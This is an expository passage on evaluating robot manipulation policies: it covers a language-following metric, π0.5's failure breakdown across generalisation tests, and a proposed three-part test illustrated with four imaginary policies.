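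### The right task, another task or neither

Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, in *MESA*, measured whether failures come from misunderstanding the instruction by filling every scene with objects for several possible tasks. If the instruction says to put the orange in the basket, the robot could also put an apple in the basket or the orange in a bowl. They trained seven kinds of policy on 70 tasks, with 100 demonstrations each. If *S* is the share of attempts that complete the requested task and *D* the share that complete another one instead, the language-following rate is

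L = S / (S + D).

It answers the question of how often the robot did the right task when it completed any task at all. From *S* and *L*, we can work out *D* and the share of attempts that completed neither. For π0.5, the best policy, this gives:

| Test | Right task | Another task | Neither | Language-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 63% | 9% | 28% | 88% |
| New positions | 69% | 13% | 19% | 85% |
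| New examples of familiar objects | 55% | 17% | 28% | 77% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 47% | 11% | 43% | 82% |
| New kinds of object | 26% | 33% | 40% | 44% |

*The middle two columns are calculated from the published averages. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

π0.5 failed in different ways on different tests. With new combinations of steps, it rarely did the wrong task but often completed nothing. With new kinds of object, it completed a wrong task more often than the requested one, which suggests that it had trouble connecting the object's name to its appearance.

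The language-following rate depends on how easy each task is, as well as on how well the policy understands the instruction. Suppose a policy chooses between two tasks by tossing a coin, and completes the right one 60% of the time when it tries and the other 20% of the time. Then *S* is 30%, *D* is 10% and the rate is 75%, even though the policy ignores the instruction. The rate can also understate how well a policy understands instructions about new kinds of object, if they are harder to grasp than the familiar objects around them. Wilcox and colleagues also note that the rate leaves out failed attempts at the right task. Recording which object the gripper approached, as Fang and colleagues did, would help to separate wrong choices from failed movements.

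### A three-part test

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) distinguishes changes to what a policy perceives from changes to what it has to do. Together with the failures of execution, this distinction suggests a fuller test than the invariance condition alone:

1. When a nuisance feature changes, the action should stay the same.
2. When a causal feature changes, the action should change in the right way.
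3. The robot should carry out the action well enough to complete the task.

Let f(u, v) be the place where the policy sends the gripper, given the causal features *u* and the nuisance features *v*, and let g(u) be the right place. The first two parts require

f(u, v′) = f(u, v) and f(u′, v) − f(u, v) = g(u′) − g(u).

If both conditions hold for every scene and the policy is right in one familiar scene, it will send the gripper to the right place in every scene. Repainting the wall does not change the gripper's destination, and moving the cup 30 cm moves the destination 30 cm in the same direction. The third part is still necessary because a grasp also depends on the gripper's angle, timing and force.

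The next table compares four imaginary policies that all work in the training kitchen. In the new kitchen, the walls are a different colour and the cup is 30 cm further to the right. Each policy can grasp the cup if its gripper arrives within 3 cm of the correct position.

| Policy | Shift after repainting the wall (should be 0 cm) | Shift after moving the cup (should be 30 cm) | Successful grasps after reaching the new position | Success in the new kitchen |
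|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats a memorised movement | 0 cm | 0 cm | 90% | 0% |
| B: overshoots | 0.5 cm | 45 cm | 90% | 0% |
| C: reaches the cup but grasps badly | 1 cm | 30 cm | 20% | 20% |
| D: is slightly distracted by the wall | 2 cm | 30 cm | 90% | 90% |

*For A and B, the grasping figure comes from separate trials in which an experimenter first guides the gripper to the cup.*

Measuring only the response to the wall would rank A first and D last, although D is the best policy in the new kitchen and A never succeeds there. Moving the cup as well would separate C and D from A and B, but only the grasping trials show that D is better than C.

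Altered images are enough to measure the first part. The second part also requires the right action for the changed scene, which might come from a new demonstration or from a program with access to the objects' true positions. The second part should be measured separately for each causal feature, because π0.5 usually followed a target that moved by 10 cm but often chose the wrong object when two objects swapped places. The third part requires running every policy from the same starting points, either on a real robot or in simulation. Otherwise, a policy that reaches only the easiest cups could appear better at grasping than one that also reaches the difficult ones.
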